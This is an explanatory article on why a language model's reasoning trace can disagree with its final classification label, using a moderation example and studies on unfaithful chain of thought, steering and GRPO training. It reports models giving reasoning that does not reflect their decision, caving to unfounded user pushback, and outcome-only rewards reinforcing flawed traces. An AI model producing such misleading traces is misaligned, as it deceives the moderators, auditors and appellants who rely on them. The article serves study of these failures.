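# When a language model's reasoning disagrees with its final label, and how output processing hides or reveals it

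## From a model's reasoning to a recorded label

Text classification means assigning each text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam. Conventional classifiers learn the task from many texts that people have already labeled. A large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, can often do the task without those labeled texts. It needs only categories whose names or criteria make sense in ordinary language, as Proboszcz and Cichosz point out in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026).

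Content moderation is one field where the method is spreading. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that platforms are turning to language models with the retirement of Perspective API, a scoring service that prominent platforms have used to regulate comments. The platform gives the model a post and a policy written in plain language, and asks for a verdict. The model often writes out some reasoning first. A filter or a results table needs a single value, so a script extracts one label from the model's output. People may use "the model's answer" to mean any of several things in this process, and those things do not always agree.

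### Four labels for one post

A model might be asked to label this post "hateful" or "not hateful": *A man on my bus called a woman a "[slur]" today. Nobody should have to hear that word.* The writer quotes the slur to condemn it. Philosophers of language call this mentioning a word rather than using it.

Classifiers have long failed on such posts. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a suite of tests for hate speech detectors, includes 173 denouncements that quote the hate they denounce. Two detectors built on BERT, an earlier and much smaller kind of language model, got 26.6% and 32.9% of them right, and Perspective got 15.6%. A fourth system, SiftNinja, got 79.8%, but it flagged very little overall and caught at most one in ten of the plainest hateful statements. Later models did better. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from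 Mention Censor Counterspeech* that GPT-4, since superseded, called 8.89% of replies to hate speech hateful.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which covers a downloadable model built for this kind of labelling, recommends a prompt with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and short examples near the boundary. The prompt should also specify the form of the answer, such as a bare 0 or 1, or a JSON object (a small record with named fields). *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) includes a hate speech prompt that specifies a "Reasoning" field followed by a "Prediction" field, with 1 for hate speech and 0 for none.

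The response then has two parts, which *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) calls R, the reasoning, and A, the final answer. Recent reasoning models put special tags around R, and gpt-oss-safeguard sends R and A to separate channels. In simpler set-ups, R and A appear together in one continuous text.

The *reasoning trace*, also called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes before or beside its answer. For the bus post, the model might write that the post contains a slur, that the writer is reporting someone else's words and objecting to them, and that the policy allows this. The *trace-supported label*, **t**, is the label a careful reader would conclude from the trace alone, without first seeing the model's answer. Here it is "not hateful". Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, cut the final answer off each trace and asked annotators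 which option the remaining text supported. Annotators could reply "inconclusive", so t can be missing even when there is a trace. It also always depends on judgment, and pairs of annotators in that study chose the same answer 80% of the time. If a model writes no trace, t does not exist, as in the study by Gligorić and colleagues, who let their models output only a single letter, A or B.

The *stated label*, **s**, is the label the model finally declares as its answer.

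The *extracted label*, **e**, is the label the processing script records, and the *extractor* is the rule or model that produces it. The simplest extractor searches the response for the expected words. Proboszcz and Cichosz searched for "yes" and "no", and recorded the negative class when neither appeared. This happened in at most 0.03% of responses for any combination of dataset and prompt, but it meant that a reply ending in "Maybe" was recorded as a "no".

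Some extractors also translate a model's output into different labels. Chance and Chang wanted to compare several moderation systems on reclaimed slurs, which are slurs that the targeted community now uses for itself, so they needed each system's output as either "reclaimed" or "derogatory". One system, WildGuard, reports only whether a user's request is harmful and whether a model refused it. Chance and Chang recorded a "harmful request" result as "derogatory". WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, although none of the posts was a request, and its F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was zero. That score fairly describes what a platform would get by using WildGuard this way, but "derogatory" was a value of e that WildGuard never output.

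The *reference label*, **g**, is the label that counts as correct. For the bus post it is "not hateful". In *HateCheck*, five annotators checked each case. At least four agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases, and Röttger and colleagues dropped the rest. Reference labels are seldom this clear-cut. In *HateXScore*, Hu and Lee (2026) point out that a model can give a well-reasoned explanation and still lose marks because the dataset's label is debatable. Chance and Chang used a corpus that has separate verdicts from at least five community members per post, with no single correct label, and took the majority verdict.

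Accuracy is then a simple ratio:

accuracy = (number of texts with e = g) / (number of texts)

Neither t nor s appears in it.

### How the labels come apart

The table holds g fixed at "not hateful" and shows the main ways that labeling the bus post can go wrong, or can produce the right label for a bad reason.

| Case | Relation | t | s | e | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | t = s = e, all wrong | hateful | hateful | hateful | wrong |
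| Mismatch passed through | t ≠ s, e = s | not hateful | hateful | hateful | wrong |
| Masked mismatch | t ≠ s, e = t | not hateful | hateful | not hateful | right |
| Extraction error | t = s, e ≠ s | not hateful | not hateful | hateful | wrong |
| Accidental success | e = g although s ≠ g | hateful | hateful | not hateful | right |

In a reasoning error, the model takes the slur to be the writer's own word, and the declared and recorded labels follow from that mistake. A *mismatch* means that t and s differ, as when the model reasons its way to "not hateful" and then declares "hateful". If the extractor copies the declared label, the record is wrong even though the script worked as intended. If the extractor instead picks up "not hateful" from the middle of the trace, the record is right but shows no sign of the contradiction, which is called *masking*. A plain extraction error can occur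 when a script searches for "hateful" and finds it inside "not hateful". An equally crude rule can produce an accidental success if the model considers whether the post might be "not hateful", rejects the idea and declares "hateful", but the script records "not hateful" because it appears first.

The table's rows overlap. The masked mismatch is also an accidental success, since s is wrong and e is right. Masking can also turn a correct stated label into a wrong record. This happens if the trace supports "hateful", the model correctly states "not hateful", and the extractor reads the trace. Any case where e differs from s is an extraction error in the broad sense, but the row with that name covers only the case in which the model made no error.

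With two possible labels and g fixed, t, s and e can combine in eight ways. Four of these have e = g and count as correct, but t and s both match g in only one of them. The four with e ≠ g count as errors and look identical in a file that stores only e and g, although one calls for a different model or prompt and another for a one-line change to a script.

Models sometimes contradict their own reasoning. In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) found explanations that contradicted the label in 0.4% to 3.6% of cases in three toxicity tasks. Two extractors can also disagree about the same response. Published schemes tend to cover only part of the chain. For example, Ovalle and colleagues sort responses by whether the answer is correct and whether the trace supports it, which covers t, s and g. Their scheme does not represent e separately and depends on tags around the final answer to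 keep e equal to s.

### Mismatch is visible, unfaithfulness may not be

A mismatch is a disagreement between the reasoning trace and the final answer. Anyone who has the full response can look for one by covering the answer, reading the trace and deciding which label it supports. *Unfaithful reasoning* is a trace that does not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Such a trace can still agree with the answer, so readers may not be able to detect the problem from the text alone.

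*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) is the classic statement of the problem. Turpin and colleagues added irrelevant cues to prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". The cues influenced the models' answers, but the models systematically failed to mention them in their reasoning. When the cue pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of 13 difficult reasoning tasks, and the models frequently wrote reasoning that justified the wrong answer. In those cases t = s, so a reader could have predicted the answer from the reasoning alone without learning anything about the cue.

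The same thing could happen to the bus post. Suppose every example in the prompt that contains a slur is labeled "hateful". The model might pick up that pattern, write that the post exposes new readers to a degrading word, and answer "hateful". This would count as a reasoning error in the table, which accurately describes the text, but the stated argument may not have influenced the label.

A model's reasoning can be unfaithful even without planted cues. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. When comparing the release dates of two films, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered yes 25 times out of 25 to one question and 23 times out of 25 to its reverse, and gave different dates for the same film. Each response can look coherent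 by itself, so only comparing them exposes the problem. They concede that the change of wording might lead the model to recall different facts, but they give several reasons to think the answer often comes before the reasoning. They also count some cases where the answer contradicts the reasoning above it, which a reader could catch in a single response. In 84.4% of the 45 Claude 3.7 Sonnet pairs they labeled by hand, the model at least sometimes kept the same reasoning for both questions but failed to reverse its yes or no, so one of the two answers must contradict that reasoning.

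An experiment by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, separates the two ideas most clearly. They could usually predict a model's final answer from its internal activations before it had written any reasoning. They then pushed those activations toward the wrong answer while the model wrote. Sometimes the model invented a false premise, for instance that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and argued from it to the wrong answer, so t = s. At other times its premises stayed true and the answer did not follow from them, so t ≠ s. The same kind of interference produced both results, but a count of mismatches would include only the second, so it is a poor measure of how much unfaithful reasoning there is. The conflict may also stay entirely inside the model. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a case in which a readout of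 the model's internal state gave answer B a probability of 0.72 while the trace supported C.

A mismatch shows that the trace does not account for the label, but not necessarily that the trace is unfaithful. The model may have followed something it never wrote down, or it may have judged the post as the trace describes and then written the wrong code, such as 1 when the prompt had assigned 0 to "not hateful". An extraction error, by contrast, happens after the model has finished, so it is not evidence about the model's reasoning.

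*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a trace does not, without further checks, explain the answer. For a trace to be faithful, its steps must be sound, the answer must depend on them, and the trace must disclose all the relevant causes. A step that could be negated without changing the answer therefore does not belong in the trace. The paper estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way of interpreting the model, as did 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems.

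Barez and colleagues discuss the reasonable objection that a plausible explanation can be useful even if the model reached its answer another way. A doctor can check a diagnosis against textbook reasoning whatever happened inside the network. This seems right for a single post. A moderator can test the trace as an argument by reading the bus post and seeing that the writer does condemn the slur. But if the presence of a slur settled the verdict and the talk of context came afterwards, the trace will mislead anyone who uses it to predict what else the system will remove.

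### What people read and what software acts on

OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard partly because the model can "tell you why it made the decision it made", and suggests connecting it to live posting pipelines, review queues and filters. A filter acts on e, while moderators, appeals staff and auditors read the trace. OpenAI's technical report on the models, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), warns that their chains of thought can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy in the prompt.

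Suppose the platform removes the bus post and its writer appeals. The reviewer finds a trace in the log that supports "not hateful", which makes no sense as a reason for the removal. If s was also "not hateful", the script is at fault, and an engineer can correct it and rerun it on the stored responses without changing the model. If s was "hateful", the script worked. A new rule that takes the label from the trace would improve the record, but the model's reasoning would still disagree with its final label. If the trace had supported removal, the reviewer might well have accepted it as the justification and upheld the decision, but could not have told from the text whether the slur alone had led to the removal.

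Quality checks that sample only traces have a similar gap. Every sampled trace could be sound even though the filter removes posts based on labels that contradict those traces. Hu and Lee cite the European Union's Digital Services Act as a sign of growing demand for transparency in automated decisions. A platform that meets this demand by publishing its traces gives the public evidence for t, the label the reasoning supports, even though it removed posts based on e, the label the filter used.

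## Why a model declares a label its reasoning does not support

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it turns all the text so far into a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and appends it. The stated label comes about in the same way. If x is the prompt and R is the reasoning trace, the label comes from

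P(s | x, R)

which is the probability of each label given the prompt and the trace together. Nothing in this calculation checks that s follows from R, and training that rewards only correct final answers does not add such a check. Models do learn that conclusions tend to follow from the arguments before them, so the trace usually prevails. But the prompt remains part of the input. When the model writes its label for the bus post, the slur is still there, a few lines above the sentences explaining why it does not count.

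### What the label depends on besides the trace

Cox and colleagues tested how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning. They took questions that five small models had answered correctly, 50 for each model and task, and altered the reasoning before the model answered again. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Rewriting it to imply the opposite answer changed 52% to 78% of answers when the task was to spot anachronisms, but only 10% to 38% when the task was to judge whether an action is socially acceptable. In the social task, then, the models mostly kept their correct label even though the rewritten reasoning implied the opposite.

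The last line of a trace can influence the label more than the reasoning before it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models worked solutions to arithmetic problems in which every step was correct but the last line stated a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63% to 100% of cases. The rate was 30% for Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and about 1% for a Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion. Because the models were given finished solutions, the result does not show how often they would contradict their own reasoning. It does suggest that a small classifier might wrongly label a post hateful if its trace ends by noting that a stricter policy would do so.

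Earlier turns of a conversation are also part of x. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models a question and then challenged the answer for eight more rounds. The challenges expressed doubt, appealed to experts or suggested wrong answers, but gave no new evidence. On a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 67 cases, and in 50.7% of them the trace still reached the correct answer in the first round where the model answered wrongly. In one case, the question was where tonsillar tissue is found, and the user's challenge was only "Are you sure?" The trace returned to option C, but the model answered D.

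When Li and colleagues switched the model's reasoning mode off, it gave in more often (on 30.1% of questions, against 12.0% with reasoning on), but its text supported the correct answer in only 12.8% of those cases. Reasoning made the model harder to sway overall, but when the model did give in, its text was more likely to contradict its answer. GPT-OSS-20B, which writes its reasoning in a separate channel, showed a similar mismatch. Gemma 4, which reasoned and answered in one continuous text in their tests, showed much less. Both comparisons rest on 9 to 21 cases per dataset, too few to establish that separate channels cause the mismatch.

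A language model judged what each trace concluded. In 100 cases where the trace was right and the answer wrong, a second judge, GPT-4o, chose the same letter in 86 and declined to choose in 13. Both judges read traces cut to 6,000 characters. If the cut removed the end of a long trace, neither judge could have seen the conclusion change there, so the true share of contradictions may be somewhat lower.

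### A slip at the point of declaration

The simplest explanation for a mismatch is that the model makes a slip when writing its label. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, present what looks like the cleanest case. Their Novel Operator Test defines a logical operator by its truth table, assigns True or False to some variables, and asks for the value of a chain such as ((A OP B) OP C) OP D. The number of operations is the chain's depth. Some operators are familiar, such as AND and OR. Others have invented names, such as ZENT for "exclusive or", which gives True when exactly one of its two inputs is True. The invented names test whether a model works from the definition or from memory. The test also suits the study of mismatches because a program can check every step and establish t without human judgment.

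Claude Sonnet 4, since superseded, got 31 of 450 problems wrong at depth 7. Rao and colleagues report that all 31 responses reasoned correctly through all seven steps and then gave the wrong answer. Each declared False when the correct answer was True. A separate run of 300 problems produced 34 errors. A program confirmed that all 34 chains computed True at the last step, but the recorded answers were False. The same pattern held for 17 of 19 errors on chains that mixed several operators.

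Two follow-up experiments suggest that the error occurs when the model declares its label. Rao and colleagues showed each of the 31 chains to Claude and GPT-4o in new conversations and asked what value the last step had computed. Claude answered correctly for all 31, and GPT-4o for 30. They also prompted Claude to look up the relevant row of the truth table at each step and write down the result before moving on. Claude made no errors on 300 problems with this prompt, compared with 34 on the same problems with the ordinary prompt.

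Rao and colleagues then varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. The error rate hardly changed, with 57, 53 and 51 errors out of 900 at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. They take this to mean that the problem is structural and not a matter of chance. However, the errors did not always recur on the same problems. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so a repeat run should give almost the same output, yet only 46% of the original 31 problems failed again. That is still far above the overall error rate of about 6%, so some problems are more prone to the error than others. But the result fits better with "True" and "False" having nearly equal probabilities, so that tiny differences between runs can change the label, than with a fixed defect in particular problems.

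All of these results would look much the same if the extractor were at fault. Neither the paper nor its appendices describe the rule that read True or False from each response. The standard prompt told the model to "Answer with only True or False", and Claude wrote about 348 tokens of reasoning anyway, with no agreed marker for the final answer. Text like that contains many Trues and Falses, and a script that picked the wrong one would record a model that computed True and declared False. The follow-ups do not exclude this:

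- The question about the last step measures t, the label the trace supports, and leaves open what the model declared.
- A fixed rule that misread a fixed share of responses would also give a steady rate at every temperature.
- The lookup prompt ended with a slot labelled "Final answer (True or False)", so it changed the format of the answer along with the reasoning.

Rao and colleagues ran a control with an explicit "FINAL ANSWER" marker, but only on GPT-4o at depths 2 and 5, where they were studying response length. Oddly, accuracy on ZENT was 80% at depth 7 but 100% at depth 8. Rao and colleagues suggest that at seven steps a chain becomes too long for the model to retrieve its own answer reliably, and that the model may become more careful with longer chains. That is possible, but a quirk in how Claude lays out responses of a certain length could have the same effect. They describe the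 errors as declared answers and may well be right. Reading the closing lines of the 65 responses would show whether the model declared those answers.

Li and colleagues found evidence for slips that does not depend on a script telling one "True" from another. They measured the probability of each answer letter at the point where the trace ended. Among cases with a correct trace and a wrong answer, the correct letter was the most probable in 84%, with an average probability of 0.82. These cases came mainly from rounds where the user had suggested a specific wrong letter, and Li and colleagues think the suggestion overrode the trace as the model composed its reply. Chance could explain some of them. If the software samples tokens in proportion to their probability, it will pick something other than a letter with a probability of 0.82 almost one time in five, and these cases were selected because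 the answer was wrong.

Slips may also tend toward one label. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) reports that researchers could easily decode the correct answer from the internal states of Qwen3.5 models whose scored outputs were wrong. It attributes the failure to general biases that overwrite the answer to the specific question. Such a bias toward "False" would explain why Claude's errors were all in the same direction, though nobody has looked for it inside Claude. A moderation model with a similar bias toward "hateful" would make most of its slips on harmless posts.

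### An answer settled before the reasoning

A contradiction may also begin before the first word of the trace. Cox and colleagues recorded activations, the numbers a network computes internally, at the last token of the prompt. They averaged these separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and took the difference:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

They could then score a new question by how closely the model's activations on it pointed in the direction w. The usual measure of such a score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, where 0.5 is guesswork. The AUC was at least 0.993 for all five models on questions about whether an action is acceptable, and ranged from 0.688 to 0.878 on logic puzzles.

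The difference makes sense because a model that needs the steps to find an answer is less able to commit to one before writing them. Writing out reasoning changed accuracy by less than three percentage points on the social questions, but it raised one model's accuracy on the logic puzzles from 65.4% to 89.6%. Of the four tasks Cox and colleagues used, the social one is closest to content moderation, so early commitment is a realistic concern for classifiers.

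In the steering experiment, pushing the activations along w at every token the model wrote flipped answers more often than pushing them equally far in an unrelated direction.

When a model leans toward an answer before it reasons, its trace and label usually agree because the leaning shapes both. The model can support a correct answer by stating true facts, and a wrong one by distorting a fact. For example, one steered model was asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate. Its trace equated this with whistleblowing and called whistleblowing commendable, which agreed with its final answer of yes.

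A wrong label contradicts the reasoning when the reasoning states the facts correctly. Another steered model, asked to judge the statement that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand, wrote that limes are the cheapest, as the question had said, and then answered that the statement was implausible. Stating the facts plainly in the prompt does not guarantee a contradiction, though. In a similar puzzle, a model read that Mel finished above Ada, reversed the order in its reasoning, and reached a wrong answer that followed from that reasoning.

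Cox and colleagues had a language model classify the steered errors, then rechecked a random 200 of them to see whether its verdicts were stable. In the first round, 47 of the 200 had a false premise and a conclusion that followed from it, 40 had true premises and a conclusion that did not follow, and 108 had both faults. The other five were wrongly classified as sound. These proportions are weak evidence about ordinary use, since some of the steering was strong enough to make the text incoherent. The 40 cases with true premises are the clearest mismatches, but the steering continued while the answer was being written, so it may have changed the label directly rather than through any earlier commitment. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins.

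The effect was also much weaker in the one reasoning model they tried, GPT-OSS 20B. Its early activations predicted the answer less well on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed its answers little more than a push in an unrelated direction did. They suspect that such models work out more of the answer in the reasoning trace.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* tracks nine open models on seven reasoning benchmarks. At each step of a trace, it estimates the probability that the model's internal state gives to the correct answer, counts anything above 0.3 as a commitment, and checks whether the answer has appeared in the text yet. Internal commitment and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Of the discrepancies the study flagged, 58.0% were steps in which the internal answer had already stabilized but the model kept writing. Much of this later text seems not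 to affect the answer, since replacing it with other text left accuracy essentially unchanged.

These discrepancies are in timing, and most of them should leave t and s equal. A DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters got 98.3% of answers right on a planning benchmark, although its internal and written answers were aligned only 32.9% of the time, because it reached the right answer internally before writing it in the trace. The study also classes 15.5% of the flagged discrepancies as "contradictory states", but this category compares the internal signal with whether the answer has appeared in the text, so the figure is not a mismatch rate. Because the study tracks only the correct answer, it cannot detect when a model settles early on a wrong one, which is when a contradiction is most likely.

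Garcia found early commitment in under 5% of cases while models were generating solutions, much less than Cox and colleagues found. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model has to calculate the answer to an arithmetic problem but can classify a rude remark at once. There is good evidence that when small models make quick judgments, the answer is often available before the reasoning, but little evidence yet that this causes many of the contradictions people see in practice.

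### A correct conclusion written as the wrong label

A model also has to translate its conclusion into the prompt's answer format. In Cox and colleagues' prompts, "implausible" was "(A)" for some questions and "(B)" for others. The model can reverse a correct conclusion in any such translation, including into the 0s and 1s of a moderation prompt.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, found that models sometimes contradicted their own reasoning when comparing dates, places and family members. For dates, the prompt required the model to end with "A is before B" or "A is after B". Sometimes a model worked out how B related to A, then put the names back in the required order without reversing the relation. A trace showing that B came before A would then end with "A is before B", even though the prompt had asked for no conflicting statements.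 Similarly, if a moderation prompt asks "Is this post acceptable?" and the trace ends with "No, it does not violate the policy", the model might carry the "no" over into its answer.

This is the least documented of the proposed causes. Lin and colleagues mention it among several they noticed in case studies, but don't count how often it occurs. Their main score measures whether a model's answers to different questions contradict each other, and doesn't compare any answer with its own trace. Llama-3-8B's inconsistency score of about 24% on the release dates of artworks could reflect wrong dates, a preference for the word "before", or reversed relations.

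Translation errors cannot explain every mismatch, either. In the Novel Operator Test, the trace and the answer both use "True" and "False", so there is nothing to translate. When Li and colleagues removed the answer options from their general-knowledge questions and had Qwen3-32B reply in its own words, the trace was still correct in 55.1% of first wrong answers.

A reader cannot identify the cause from the text. In one of Cox and colleagues' examples, a model noted that a sports car was older than a jeep, correctly deduced that it was also older than a wagon, and then accepted the statement that it was the newest. The experimenters had pushed the model toward "yes", but the text reads as if the model had confused "oldest" with "newest". An experiment could distinguish mistakes in using the label codes from an early leaning toward "hateful" by swapping the codes, so that 0 means "hateful"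 and 1 means "not hateful". The mistakes should change when the codes do, while the leaning should remain.

### A label written before its explanation

When a prompt asks for the label first, the model chooses the label s from P(s | x) and then writes the explanation R from P(R | x, s). Because of this order, the label cannot depend on the explanation, but experiments are needed to find how often the two disagree.

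Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) offer an indirect answer in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*. They trained five language models to imitate simple classifiers, including a decision tree seven levels deep and a fictional procedure for approving mortgages. Given the same input, a model could produce either an answer, which was just the class, or an explanation, which went through the decisions one by one and ended with the class. A program could therefore check whether the two agreed, without relying on a judge.

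| Task and set-up | Answer accuracy | Explanation accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, no prior reasoning | 45.0–52.0% | 97.5–99.5% | 43.5–50.5% |
| Decision tree, reasoning first | 71.5–87.5% | 71.5–87.5% | 99.5–100% |
| Mortgages, no prior reasoning | 81.0–86.5% | 93.5–99.0% | 82.0–87.5% |
| Mortgages, reasoning first | 97.0–100% | 97.0–100% | 100% |

The ranges cover the five models, each trained on answers and explanations together. When the models did not reason first, they could not work through seven decisions before writing a single digit, so their answers on the decision tree were about as accurate as coin flips. In their explanations, they made the same decisions one at a time and were nearly always correct. When the models first wrote out some short reasoning and used it for both the answer and the explanation, the two almost always agreed.

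The models generated the answer and the explanation separately, so neither could influence the other. When a response puts the label first, the model can write the explanation to fit it. Contradictions should then be rarer than these figures suggest, and some of the agreement will be rationalization. After labeling the bus post "hateful", a model may observe that the writer condemns the slur, which exposes the error, or it may give a reason why quoting a slur is harmful, which hides the error.

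A reasoning model writes a trace before it fills in any fields, so its label can depend on that trace even if the label field comes first. The explanation field is then a second account of the decision, which may differ from the trace.

Putting the reasoning first improves agreement, but it does not ensure a correct label. On the decision tree, it made the explanations less accurate, because the compressed reasoning contained mistakes that both the explanation and the answer repeated. When Cahlik and colleagues randomly flipped decisions in one trained model's reasoning sequences, almost all of the changes carried over to both outputs.

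## How training loosens or tightens the link between reasoning and label

The models in Cahlik and colleagues' experiment learned from examples in which the reasoning always led to the label. Many reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own responses and a program scores them. If the program scores only the final answer, this training can either strengthen or weaken the link between reasoning and label.

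### A reward for the label alone

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a common method of this kind. For each question the model writes a group of responses, each with a trace and an answer. A script extracts the answers and compares them with the reference label. In the simplest version, the reward r is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Each response then gets an *advantage*, which is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

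A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training raises the probability of every token in a response if the response's advantage is positive, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A cap limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and many versions add a KL penalty for drifting away from the original model.

Suppose a moderation model in training writes four responses about the bus post, whose reference label is "not hateful".

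| Response | t | s | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | not hateful | not hateful | 1 | +1 |
| B | hateful | not hateful | 1 | +1 |
| C | not hateful | hateful | 0 | −1 |
| D | hateful | hateful | 0 | −1 |

Response A observes that the writer condemns the slur. Response B argues that any appearance of a slur breaks the policy, but still answers "not hateful". Both earn the full reward because their final labels are correct. The advantage applies to the whole response, so training makes the model more likely to repeat B's bad argument and to ignore that argument when choosing a label. Response C reasons as well as A but gives the wrong label, so training makes its good reasoning less likely. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the divergence between reasoning and answers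 to both effects.

The penalty on C also helps, because it lowers the probability of writing "hateful" after a trace that supports "not hateful". Whether training loosens or tightens the link therefore depends on how often each kind of response occurs. It also depends on the script, because the reward compares e with g. If the script picked up "not hateful" from the middle of C's trace, training would reward C even though its final label is "hateful".

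### Mismatches after training on answers

Huang and colleagues measured how GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, affected this link in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that takes images and video as well as text. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was consistent with its reasoning trace. On MMVU, a set of questions about videos, 82.3% of responses were consistent after training on worked examples, and 79.7% after GRPO was added. On MathVista, a set of math problems with pictures, the rate fell from 85.2% to 81.3%. Human experts checked 50 responses from each set and also found declines, though of only two responses on one set and three on the other. Most of the mismatches on MMVU existed before reinforcement learning, and GRPO raised the mismatch rate by 2.6 percentage points.

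Huang and colleagues also examined Video-R1-7B, another model trained with GRPO. On MMVU, 18.4% of its responses had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, like response C. Only 2.5% had the mismatch that outcome-only training rewards, wrong reasoning and a correct answer, like response B. The model's reported accuracy on MMVU was 62.9%, so about half of its wrong answers followed correct reasoning.

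Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-CARE*, report a lower figure. Their questions show first-person video of an everyday task and ask what the person should do next. After GRPO, the reasoning supported the answer in only 57.9% of responses, according to GPT-4.1. In one inconsistent response, the trace suggested moving the ball to the golf tee, but the answer was to hit the ball with the club. Requiring the reasoning to support the answer is a stricter test than looking for mismatches, because a vague trace can fail it without supporting any other answer. The comparison covers only models trained by reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much the training reduced consistency.

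The reward is not the only cause of mismatches between reasoning and answer. When Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty and left the reward unchanged, consistency rose to 70.0%. They point out that a trace is usually much longer than an answer, so most of the penalty falls on the trace. That would keep the reasoning close to what the original model wrote while the answer moved toward whatever earned the reward.

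The case closest to content moderation is *OS-Oracle*, in which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a critic model to check each action a computer-using agent proposes, give its reasons, and then answer Yes or No. During GRPO, the critic sometimes gave reasons that supported an action and then rejected it. After training, its verdicts agreed with its reasons on 90.51% of 738 test actions and disagreed on the other 70. The paper gives no rate for the critic before GRPO, so these mismatches too may have started before the reinforcement learning.

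In *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) sample several answers after each reasoning trace. A trace's value is the average reward of its answers, and its advantage depends on how it compares with other traces. Each answer also has an advantage, which depends on how it compares with all the answers. They call a trace and answer inconsistent when their advantages have opposite signs, which doesn't necessarily mean that the answer contradicts the reasoning. They found this inconsistency in 25.65% of pairs when the model predicted a robot arm's path and 24.83% when it drew boxes around objects.

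Calculating this rate doesn't require reading the trace. Suppose a trace about the bus post leads to the right label three times out of four, in a group where half of all labels are right. The trace has a positive advantage and its one wrong label has a negative one, so that pair counts as inconsistent. Now suppose another trace argues for "hateful", but the model answers "not hateful" all four times, and that label is right. Every advantage is positive, so the rate is zero, even though the reasoning and label disagree in all four responses. Wang and colleagues did show that the same trace often leads to answers of very different quality, so a single answer is a noisy way to score a trace.

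### Why rewarding answers can still improve reasoning

There is a good argument on the other side. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, accept that GRPO rewards some bad traces, and ask what it does on average. Let p be the probability that the model writes a correct trace, meaning one that is logically accurate and complete. Let α be the probability of a right answer after a correct trace, β the probability of a right answer after an incorrect one, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. For a large group, the average advantages are

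correct trace: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

incorrect trace: −p(α − β) / σ

If α is greater than β, correct traces gain probability and incorrect ones lose it, even though the reward depends only on answers. With p = 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 0.6, the average reward is 0.75 and σ is about 0.43, so the average advantage is about +0.35 for a correct trace and −0.35 for an incorrect one. A response like B still gets its full reward, but responses with incorrect traces get a lower reward on average.

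The proof assumes that correct traces lead to right answers more often than incorrect ones do, and that the group is large and contains both right and wrong answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption can fail when a model has learned a bias that happens to produce right answers, in which case training may reinforce the bad reasoning. This could easily happen in moderation. If careless annotators had marked every post containing a slur as hateful, the trace that correctly applies the policy to the bus post would lead to a label that training penalizes. The second assumption fails when every answer in a group is right. All the advantages are then zero, so training does not discourage any flawed traces in that group.

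The experiments compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained further by a method in the GRPO family. The usual score, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. As K increased, the base model's score caught up with the trained model's and even passed it. Wen and colleagues then counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, as judged by a smaller model that checked each trace several times. Under this stricter score, the trained model stayed ahead at every K up to 1,024 on two recent sets of competition math problems. Its advantage was less clear on two easier sets, and it had none on a set that contained many physics questions.

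They also repeated the training and tracked its progress. The share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose from the first steps. But after 180 steps, when the model almost always answered most of the easier training questions correctly, a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. This would be expected if the model learns nothing from groups with no wrong answers.

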